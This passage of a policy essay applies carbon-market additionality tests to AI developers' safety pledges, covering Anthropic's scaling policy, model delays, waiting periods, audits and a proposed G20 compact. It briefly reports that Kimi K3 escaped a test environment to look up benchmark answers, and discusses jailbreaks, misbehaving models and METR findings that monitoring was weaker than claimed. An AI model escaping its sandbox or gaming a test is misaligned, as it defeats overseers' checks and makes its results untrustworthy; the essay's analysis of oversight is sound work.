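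Earlier revisions were smaller but followed a similar pattern. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that rushed tests had been of lower quality, and that it thought theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks in question. Still, both changes suggest that the original wording required more than the company was prepared to do.

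The safeguards that Anthropic kept are harder to interpret. They may have been additional in 2025, when the company had said it would hold a model back without them. In 2026 it dropped that commitment but kept the safeguards, so it may have wanted them for other reasons, such as to protect its reputation or prevent accidents. If so, it already planned to keep them, and promising to do so deserves less credit than introducing them did.

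### Did the frameworks change what companies did?

Karnofsky and Habryka argued about this in the comments on version 3. Karnofsky thinks the general approach of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards has had quite a significant impact on company behaviour, and he sees significant elements of it in SB 53 and the EU code. His evidence is mostly what he has seen at Anthropic, where he began advising on the policy about a year after its adoption and has worked full-time since January 2025.

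Karnofsky's best example concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy. Largely because of the policy, researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who would be exempt, and get partner companies to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and meeting the policy was a goal they shared.

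This is a direct claim about the counterfactual from someone in a good position to know, which is more than most carbon projects can offer. But he also helped invent the approach, works for the company and is married to its president. He includes some evidence against his own case. He is unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth all the effort, and concedes that the researchers might otherwise have done something equally useful. He considers the policy's effect on security mixed.

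Habryka first suggested that most safety efforts at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 were oriented around the policy. Karnofsky said this didn't sound "remotely right", because a policy can organise work without being the only reason for it. Habryka then lowered his estimate to 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic, apparently meaning its safety-related work. He mentioned cybersecurity, communications and the choice of which safeguards to build. His figure is an outsider's impression rather than a count of staff or spending.

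Although Habryka is the critic, his figure doesn't contradict Karnofsky's claim of a significant effect. He was arguing that people worried about AI had put too much effort into frameworks and too little into direct regulation, so for him a high share showed how much effort the policy had taken up. The share also doesn't measure how much safety work the frameworks added. Suppose 200 people at a company work on safety, and 30 to 40 of them are on projects that exist because of its framework. If 25 of them would otherwise have worked on other safety projects, the framework has added the work of only 5 to 15 people and redirected the other 25.

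They also disagreed about the laws. Habryka thought that the regulation gaining support did not much resemble the frameworks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Karnofsky on this point. He credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks, and with the idea that later became law in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He adds that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

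The text of SB 53 partly supports both sides. It requires thresholds, safeguards and a published framework, which is plainly the companies' format. But it doesn't require a pause or any particular safeguard, so it omits most of what the if-then commitments said developers would do once a model crossed a threshold. Karnofsky accepts that regulation has not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards. He thinks legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do.

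California's experience fits that view. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. A year later he signed SB 53, which was less strict. Two bills are too few to show that the frameworks caused the different outcomes, but if they did, the first companies to publish frameworks deserve some credit for what the law now makes their competitors do. Testing only each company's own conduct would miss this effect, just as testing wind farms one at a time misses any effect on the whole industry.

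### Whether a strict legal test would discourage new laws

If outsiders credited only what exceeds the law, a developer could lose credit when a new law required something it already did. For instance, a developer that already pays for outside audits would no longer stand out if every company had to have them. The CDM's E- rule was an attempt to solve this problem for governments.

A law that requires audits would end the credit a developer gets for paying for them voluntarily. But it would also make the developer's competitors pay for audits, which could be worth more to the developer than the credit it loses. The owner of a carbon project, by contrast, gains little when other factories have to burn off their methane. The reward for AI restraint is also mostly goodwill, which is worth less to a government than China's share of the income from HFC-23 credits.

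Nobody yet rewards AI developers only for exceeding the law, so the evidence on whether such rewards would lead them to oppose regulation is indirect. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, even though the law would require several things the company was already doing voluntarily. Its policy also recommends that third parties oversee all the leading developers, possibly through national regulation. Karnofsky says that one of the original purposes of the frameworks was for companies' practices to become law. This is some evidence against the worry, but a company gives up little by supporting a law that mostly requires what it already does. Anthropic was more hesitant about SB 1047, asking for amendments and then saying only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

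New York may be an example of resistance. An early version of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Anthropic's yearly outside review therefore still exceeds what New York's law requires. Nothing suggests that any company opposed the requirement in order to keep the credit it got for voluntary audits, and the cost of audits is a simpler explanation.

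SB 53 lets California fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which may give them a stronger incentive to promise less. Anthropic removed its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect, but the fines are unlikely to be the main reason, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document, as Anthropic did.

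Governments might have a reason to delay AI laws if they wanted to trade restraint for concessions from a rival. A country would have less to offer if its own law already required its most capable models to be held back. No government is known to have delayed an AI law for that reason. The federal order against state laws was about the burden they placed on companies.

An assessor could reduce the incentive by crediting a practice for the years before the law required it. Anthropic would then keep its credit in California for having a public framework from September 2023 to the end of 2025, whatever the state did later. The assessor could also ignore a new law for a fixed period, but the CDM's Board proposed seven years for clean-energy subsidies, which is more than twice as long as AI safety frameworks have existed.

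## AI models held back, weakened or delayed

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but not to withhold or delay models. A developer that withholds or delays a model anyway seems to be giving up money, which would be good evidence that its restraint is additional. Investment analysis under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) tested whether a project would pay for itself without carbon credits. The equivalent test for AI is whether holding a model back would have paid for itself without any praise for the developer.

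### A delay as an investment

In this invented example, a developer can release a new model now or first spend 30 days improving its safeguards. Each day of delay costs $5 million in profit, or $150 million in all. In the meantime, the computing power set aside for the new model can serve customers of the old one, which earns $30 million and brings the net cost of the delay to $120 million.

A serious incident, such as a large cyberattack carried out with the model, would cost the developer $4 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. The better safeguards halve the chance of one. The developer's net gain from the delay is:

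(fall in the chance of an incident × cost of an incident) − cost of the delay

| Chance of an incident without the delay | Chance with the delay | Expected saving | Net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | $80m | −$40m | Loses money, so it passes |
| 5% | 2.5% | $100m | −$20m | Loses money, so it passes |
| 6% | 3% | $120m | $0 | Breaks even |
| 7% | 3.5% | $140m | +$20m | Pays for itself, so it fails |

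The delay looks like a sacrifice if the developer puts the risk of an incident at 5 percent, but like an ordinary business decision at 7 percent. Validators could check a wind farm's costs against contracts, but no AI developer has a long enough record of comparable incidents to distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 7 percent one.

The delay pays for itself even at 5 percent if the spare computing power earns $60 million instead of $30 million, or if courts become stricter and an incident costs the developer $5 billion.

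The test counts only the developer's own costs. If an incident would also cost everyone else $40 billion, the delay at 5 percent saves them an expected $1 billion, whether or not it is additional. A delay that fails the test may still be very useful, but the developer had its own reasons to delay.

### Commercial reasons for caution

Computing power is scarce, so a developer that uses less of it for training can serve more paying customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power out of research that makes models more capable. Their example company cuts that research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. This would slow the company's research but could raise its income for a while.

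Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides a limited stock of computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, giving safety research more computing power delays new capabilities if it is taken from capability research, but not if it is taken from customers. An assessor judging a pause would therefore need to know how the developer used its chips during that time.

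Liability is another motive. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and extra testing may be cheaper than losing such a case. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls liability a vital tool but says it isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. In the example above, the developer would pay $4 billion for an incident that costs everyone else ten times as much.

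Caution can also attract staff and customers. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become more interested in the practice and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

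Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Both claims can be true, but the more recruits and customers Anthropic gains by being cautious, the less it gives up overall.

Reputation is hard to handle in the test because part of it is the reward that the test is supposed to exclude. When a bank buys a model for its good defences against misuse, the sale is ordinary income and belongs in the calculation. Public admiration for delaying a release plays the role of the carbon credit, so it should be left out. A delay that is worthwhile for the developer only because of this admiration is additional, just like a wind farm that is profitable only because of credits. In practice, it would be hard to tell how much the admiration contributed to a sale or a job application.

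Finally, a developer may want to keep its methods from rivals. A competitor can train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American development would leave Chinese companies weaker models to distil and less to steal. They count this as a benefit to the United States, but a company has the same reason to keep its best model private.

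### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Publishing weights is irreversible because anyone can copy them, and anyone with a copy can change the model.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at hacking during the later stages of training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model had the source code, a hint and three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

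Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from Moonshot's test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The better baseline for judging Moonshot's restraint is the version of the new model trained on the full data. The released model, trained with some of that data removed, scored 9.5 percentage points lower on hacking. It is still more than twice as good at hacking as its predecessor, K3, but that comparison is less useful because Moonshot was unlikely to release K3 again. Carbon regulators never see the counterfactual, but Moonshot trained something close to it and published the score.

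The effect on attackers is smaller than 9.5 points, because they could already use DeepSeek's model. Without the removal, Moonshot's model would have raised the best score among these open models from 85.7 to 90.5 percent, so the removal prevented an increase of 4.8 points. Attackers may also be able to retrain the published model on security data and recover some of what it lost.

Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By its account, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard may be easy to meet. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in Import AI (2026), found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven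 months earlier. If the gap had stayed that wide, Moonshot could have met its standard without curbing the model's hacking ability. Outsiders can't check whether the full version would have caught up, because Moonshot's test is internal.

The commercial cost appears to have been low. The released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, according to Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi site. That is less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the top open model. But this score doesn't prove that the removal had no commercial cost, because the full version might have coded even better, and the comparison that Maier describes covers only hacking.

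Moonshot also stood to gain, because a model with weaker hacking skills gives the Chinese and American governments less reason to act against the company. About a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The American government had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. The Chinese proposal probably came too late to prompt the removal, which Moonshot had to decide on during training, but the company may have known that rules were coming.

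One test result is a good sign that the removal went beyond Moonshot's usual practice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The company therefore seems to have changed its approach within a few months. It is much less clear that the change passes the investment test, because a measure that costs little needs only a small commercial benefit to pay for itself, and avoiding trouble with two governments could easily be enough.

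### Anthropic restricts access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. It gave access to large technology and security companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so defenders needed time to fix the flaws in their own systems first. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later made Mythos his main example of the dangers of AI, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). In June he called for mandatory government testing (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

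There are several commercial explanations for the same decision:

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of cyberattacks | Defenders get access first, and others follow once safeguards improve | Anthropic chose partners that could secure widely used software |
| Too little computing power | A high price, and wider access once capacity grows | The price was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use |
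| Fear of distillation | Rival developers get no access | Google and Microsoft were among the partners |
| Publicity | A prominent announcement of a model that few people can buy | This happened, but it fits the other explanations too |

Fear of distillation looks like the weakest explanation, although contracts may have stopped the partners from copying the model. A shortage of computing power is harder to dismiss. In March, before the announcement, Fortune reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic described the model as expensive to run. A shortage can explain why few organisations got access, but a company that is merely short of chips can raise the price until demand falls, and doesn't need to choose customers by what software they maintain. Anthropic could, however, have chosen these organisations partly because they were large customers it wanted to please.

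If a chip shortage and a concern for safety were both real reasons for restricting a model, only part of the restriction counts as additional. Suppose the shortage would have kept the model off general sale for three months, and the danger of attacks justified five. The developer can sincerely give safety as its reason for all five months, but only the last two are additional.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers that block misuse improve, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The circumstances in which it resumes could help show whether the main constraint was safety or computing power. If it resumes when the classifiers pass a test that it published beforehand, even though chips are still scarce, the main constraint was probably safety. If it resumes when a new data centre opens and the classifiers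 are no better, it was probably computing power.

OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, raises similar doubts. OpenAI said people might use the model for fake news or spam, released larger versions in stages, and published the full model that November. It had no product based on the model, so the delay lost it little revenue, and the decision drew a lot of attention. On the other hand, OpenAI had published its previous model openly, and attention was the only obvious commercial reason to treat this one differently. The delay was therefore probably additional, but its effect was limited because two computer science graduates released their own copy of the model in August.

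### Anthropic delays training its next model

Anthropic also postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company did so mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

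The delay probably matters more to Anthropic's competitive position than to the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Crediting Anthropic with slowing dangerous AI by six weeks would therefore overstate the effect, even if the delay was entirely additional.

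The six-week figure also depends on whether training could have started in November. If the necessary chips or data would not have been ready until mid-December, about half of the delay would have happened anyway. A training schedule from before the decision could show this. The essay can't have caused the delay, because Amodei published it on 30 November, after Anthropic had postponed the training.

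Protecting weights is in the company's own interest, so some delay might have paid for itself. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. In the worked example, a low risk of an incident makes a delay more likely to pass the investment test, so a developer that wants credit for its sacrifice has a reason to describe the risk as low. However, Anthropic wants stricter laws, which gives it a reason to describe the risk as high, and this makes its assurance somewhat more believable.

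Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day the essay appeared. This could mean investors expected caution to be profitable, but the evidence is weak because the shares were already rising. They had been below $83 the week before and must have reached about $91.50 before that day's gain.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

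Amodei's essay also proposes a legal limit on using AI to improve AI. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses 14 days as far too little. He calculates that even with six more generations of models before humans lose control, the waits would add only 84 days.

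His calculation assumes that every day of waiting is new. But a developer may already leave an interval between finishing a model and using it for this research, for instance to test it. If W is the required wait and G is the interval it would leave anyway, the wait adds W − G days, or nothing if G is larger. For some invented intervals:

| Interval left anyway | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 60-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
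|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13 days | 59 days | 89 days |
| 10 days | 4 days | 50 days | 80 days |
| 30 days | 0 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 75 days | 0 days | 0 days | 15 days |

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives some evidence of its earlier practice, describing a 24-hour alignment review before staff began using an early version widely. If that was still its practice in November, nearly all of the 14 days are additional. If Anthropic had by then begun testing models for a week or two before using them internally, the pledge mostly describes what it already planned to do.

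Anthropic chose 14 days, and Häggström criticises Amodei for not adopting the 60-day wait unless competitors do the same. A company that already left 60 days could have promised 60 without changing its practice. Anthropic's reluctance suggests that the longer wait would be a real burden, and therefore that a law requiring it would change what Anthropic does.

The effect of a required delay also depends on when the waiting period starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, points out that it could start from an early version of the model, the final version, or any version similar enough to the final one. Suppose a developer must wait 60 days but can start counting from a similar version that it saved 40 days before training ended, so only 20 days remain after training. If the developer would have spent 30 days on tests after training anyway,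 the rule causes no extra delay.

The post proposes starting the waiting period when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. As with the CDM's public list of notices, the developer could not change the date later.

Researchers have also estimated how much a wait would slow AI progress. Lifland expects a 60–90 day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.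 If developers would wait for part of that time anyway, these estimates are presumably too high.

The longer the required wait, the larger the share of it that is additional. If developers would wait 10 days anyway, 29 percent of a 14-day wait is additional, compared with 83 percent of a 60-day wait. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier, and 96 percent of that wait would be additional. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such lags about as good as, or slightly worse than, a limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research. The limit would also be easier to test for additionality if developers had to publish audited figures, as Larsen and Dean propose. An assessor could then compare the limit with each developer's earlier share, although that share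 might have changed even without the limit.

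## Which tests carry over to AI pledges, and which do not

An assessor needs the developer's schedule to tell whether a delay was real. Most of the other tests also depend on information that developers rarely publish. The table shows what an assessor would need for each test and which carbon-market failure would probably recur.

| Test | What the assessor needs | Who has it | Failure likely to recur | Use for AI pledges |
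|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Laws in force or signed, in each place | Anyone | Governments delay laws to keep earning credit | Good |
| Prior plans | Dated contracts, budgets and training schedules | The developer, its auditor, its suppliers | Developers backdate papers, or file notices whether or not they need the reward | Good, but mainly for ruling measures out |
| Investment analysis | The cost of the measure, and the chance and cost of an incident | The developer knows the cost, but nobody knows the risk | Developers choose assumptions that make the measure look unprofitable | Poor |
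| Common practice | What every other leading developer does | Each developer, and partly the public | The result depends on which peers count | Fair, if repeated often |
| Statistical comparison | Similar developers that made no pledge | Hardly anyone, because so few exist | The comparison group is missing or badly matched | Very poor |
| Category lists | How common and how costly each type of measure is | Auditors who work with several developers | Measures stay on the list after they become normal | Fair, if entries expire quickly |
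| Discounting | The share of past claims that were true | Nobody yet | Developers that needed the reward drop out | Poor until someone measures that share |

The prior-plans test can already settle one case for Anthropic, the White House Accord's promise to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. Talks on the Accord began around 21 September 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would put evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. The promise therefore added little or nothing to Anthropic's plans.

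### Few developers, and they copy one another

Researchers could compare each protected forest with many unprotected ones. For the Accord, the obvious comparison is with Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign. But a signatory would improve its safety practices more than both of them by chance one time in three. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, the assessor would need 19 companies that hadn't signed.

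Comparing all six signatories with the two non-signatories, Microsoft and Amazon, appears to give stronger evidence, but the calculation assumes that signing was random, and the companies chose whether to sign. Under that assumption, Microsoft and Amazon would be the two that improved least by chance only one time in 28, because there are 28 ways to pick two companies out of eight.

Comparing developers that signed a pledge with those that didn't understates the pledge's effect when non-signers copy signers. Suppose a pledge leads one developer to run 30 more safety tests a year, and a rival that didn't sign runs 20 more to keep up. The pledge has added 50 tests, but comparing the two companies shows an effect of only 10. Copying is also hard to detect in practice. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their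 training to improve safety after a wave of incidents with misbehaving models. One company may have followed the other, or both may have reacted to the same incidents.

Practices also change within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological or chemical weapons, adopted since the company's previous report. A baseline drawn from the earlier report would already have been out of date.

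The common-practice test works better with small numbers, but one company can reverse the result. For instance, whether the Accord's promise of outside evaluation passed depended on whether Meta counted as having outside evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* strengthens the case for counting it, because Meta took part with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the report's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

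### What a false positive costs

Unlike a carbon credit, an AI pledge doesn't give anyone the right to do more harm, so wrongly crediting a pledge usually results in nothing worse than undeserved praise.

A pledge that adds little restraint does more harm if it leads to lighter regulation. Suppose a legislature shelves a bill requiring six developers to hire auditors because all six have pledged to hire them. Four would have done so anyway, the pledge persuades a fifth, and the sixth breaks its word. Five developers then hire auditors, which is one more than with neither pledge nor law, but one fewer than the law would have required.

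A country might also use a pledge to win a concession from a rival. Suppose it promises to hold back a model it never meant to release, and the rival agrees to delay one of its own models in return. The rival has made a bad deal, but its delay still adds to overall restraint. If the rival instead lifts limits on chip exports, the first country can train more powerful models. Its promise then works much like a non-additional offset, which allows more emissions without cutting any elsewhere.

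An assessor can therefore be lenient with a pledge that earns only goodwill, but a pledge offered in place of a law, or in exchange for something that adds to the danger, needs much stronger evidence.

### Whether a measure was new, and whether it reduced risk

An additionality test doesn't show whether a measure made AI safer. Anthropic's training delay, for example, may have been entirely additional without slowing dangerous AI by much. A safeguard that a developer always planned isn't additional, but it might still prevent a catastrophe.

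A recent review of Anthropic's safety claims shows why the two questions need separate answers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

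A simple calculation with invented figures shows what follows for pledges. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being capable of a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance of attempting one if capable, and a 50 percent chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries:

| Chance that the model is capable | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 points |
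| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 points |

In the first row, the risk is low with or without safeguards, so a year without a disaster is weak evidence that they work. The same safeguards are worth fifty times as much in the second row. A pledge to introduce them early could therefore be additional and achieve almost nothing at first, but matter a great deal later if they still work on a more capable model.

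In its report, Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm. This separation makes a pledge to add safeguards easier to assess, because the pledge can be credited only under the second argument, which the METR reviewers found less convincing. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor with only the public version would probably have given the safeguards too much credit.

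Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

### Lodging dated plans with an auditor

Developers could improve the prior-plans test by giving an auditor their safety plans, budgets and training schedules before any talks on a pledge begin. The auditor would later compare the pledge with these plans, which nobody could backdate because the auditor would already have them. Because the Accord went from a dinner conversation to a signing in about a week, developers would have to submit plans regularly, perhaps every three months, rather than wait for talks.

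A developer would then have a reason to understate its plans. If it intends to run 18 outside tests but lists only 12, a pledge to run 18 appears to add 6. The auditor can correct for this once it has a few years of records. If the developer's last four plans listed 44 tests in total and it ran 66, it usually runs one and a half times as many as it plans. The auditor should then read a plan for 12 as a plan for 18, which means the pledge adds no tests. The auditor can also check the plan against what the board approved.

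Some auditors now have the necessary access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's. But outsiders may not see much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A finding on additionality should be easier to publish, because the auditor can state that a measure was in the plan on a certain date without describing the technology.

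Paying evaluators is a harder problem. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no settled way to fund this work and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they report it. Carbon developers paid the firms that checked their projects, with poor results. AI developers could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators.

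More basically, Cotra worries that plans to audit AI companies are premature, because companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. This is a serious problem for judging risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Checking whether a contract predates a pledge is much simpler, and an auditor can do it before the science of AI risk matures.

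### A list of measures that expires

An assessor could also publish a list of measures it presumes are additional. To qualify, a measure might have to be costly, not required by law, and used by no more than one leading developer. A waiting period before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one could qualify today, since Anthropic has adopted one only as an experiment, but publishing a safety framework could not.

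The list should expire after about six months, because the CDM's three years would be far too long for AI. But the assessor shouldn't remove a measure as soon as it becomes common. If one developer adopts a measure in January and three others copy it by April, immediate removal would deny credit to a fifth developer that copies it later, although the list is meant to encourage copying. A fixed period gives all of them credit, though some would have acted anyway.

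As in carbon markets, the assessor would need a negative list of measures that no longer earn credit, alongside the positive list of measures that do. Developers would lobby to add measures they found cheap to the positive list, so someone independent of them should write both.

### Less credit for unproven claims

For many measures, nobody will be able to prove whether the pledge caused them. An assessor could give these measures partial credit, but that only matters if the credit has a use, such as helping a legislature decide how long to postpone a law. A legislature willing to wait a year in exchange for measures that the pledge was shown to have caused might wait three months for measures whose cause is uncertain.

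Partial credit would encourage companies to open their records. Suppose six companies claim that a pledge changed what they did, and three of them are right. Without further evidence, each claim gets half credit. If two of the three produce documents that prove their claims, they get full credit. Only one of the remaining four claims is true, so each now gets a quarter of the credit. The company with a true claim and no documents gets less than it should, but the others have a good reason to keep better records.

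The figures of a half and a quarter are only illustrations. An assessor of AI pledges would have to guess the size of a discount, whereas carbon regulators can base theirs on evaluations of thousands of projects.

### How this would work for the Manchester Compact

States could make pledges of the same kind. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

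- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The summit is due in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). This gives governments a year to hold back laws and then present them in Manchester as concessions. Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Nothing suggests it is waiting to gain credit. But if an assessor compares each country's promises with its laws on the day of signing, the countries that have done least beforehand will look the most generous.

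The assessor could avoid this by setting a cut-off date of 30 November 2026 and counting any later law towards the Compact. This is the same approach as the CDM's E- rule and shares its weakness, since countries would get credit for laws they were going to pass anyway.

The Compact can also be compared with a recent G20 agreement. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September all 20 members backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones. A Compact that left independent checks to existing regulators, with no new powers, would add very little to that position, but a promise to create a body that could inspect developers would clearly depart from it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes American reservations and a tight timetable, which make a Compact without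 new powers more likely.

Each of the designs for companies is harder to use between states. Governments could lodge their plans with an international auditor, and their public budgets would help show what they already intended to do. Britain's latest Budget put another £500 million towards testing advanced AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, so a promise in Manchester to fund such work would partly repeat it. But no auditor has the access to a military AI programme that an employee would have.

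A list of presumed-additional measures might work better, because it relies less on secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could be a starting point. But Britain hosts the summit and its own institute drafts the standards, so Britain could choose measures it already takes. Similarly, a company wrote the first draft of the White House Accord.

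Discounting would probably fail between rivals. If the United States and China each count an unproven week of the other's delay as half a week, each will want two weeks from the other for every week it gives. No exchange can satisfy both, so they would need a way to verify each other's delays before they could trade them.

Even a deep promise might not reduce risk. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which leaders of the AI Security Institute told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. No state can therefore guarantee the first of the Compact's aims. But a state can promise to fund research or to hold models back, and an assessor could test those promises for additionality.

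### The case against the standard

Salzman and Weisbach see a double standard in how offsets are treated, and the same could happen with AI pledges. Governments have several ways to deal with free riders besides additionality tests. American electric car subsidies used to cover roughly the first 200,000 cars from each manufacturer, on the theory that a company needs less help once it has experience. Medicare and Social Security deliberately include many people who could manage without them, because a programme that benefits almost everyone keeps its political support.

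The Medicare argument partly applies to AI pledges. If all the leading developers sign a pledge, including those that already comply, they may later support a law that makes it binding. A strict test could break up that coalition by treating half of its members' signatures as worthless. Case-by-case proof is also expensive and intrusive, a common complaint about the job-search rules for unemployment benefits.

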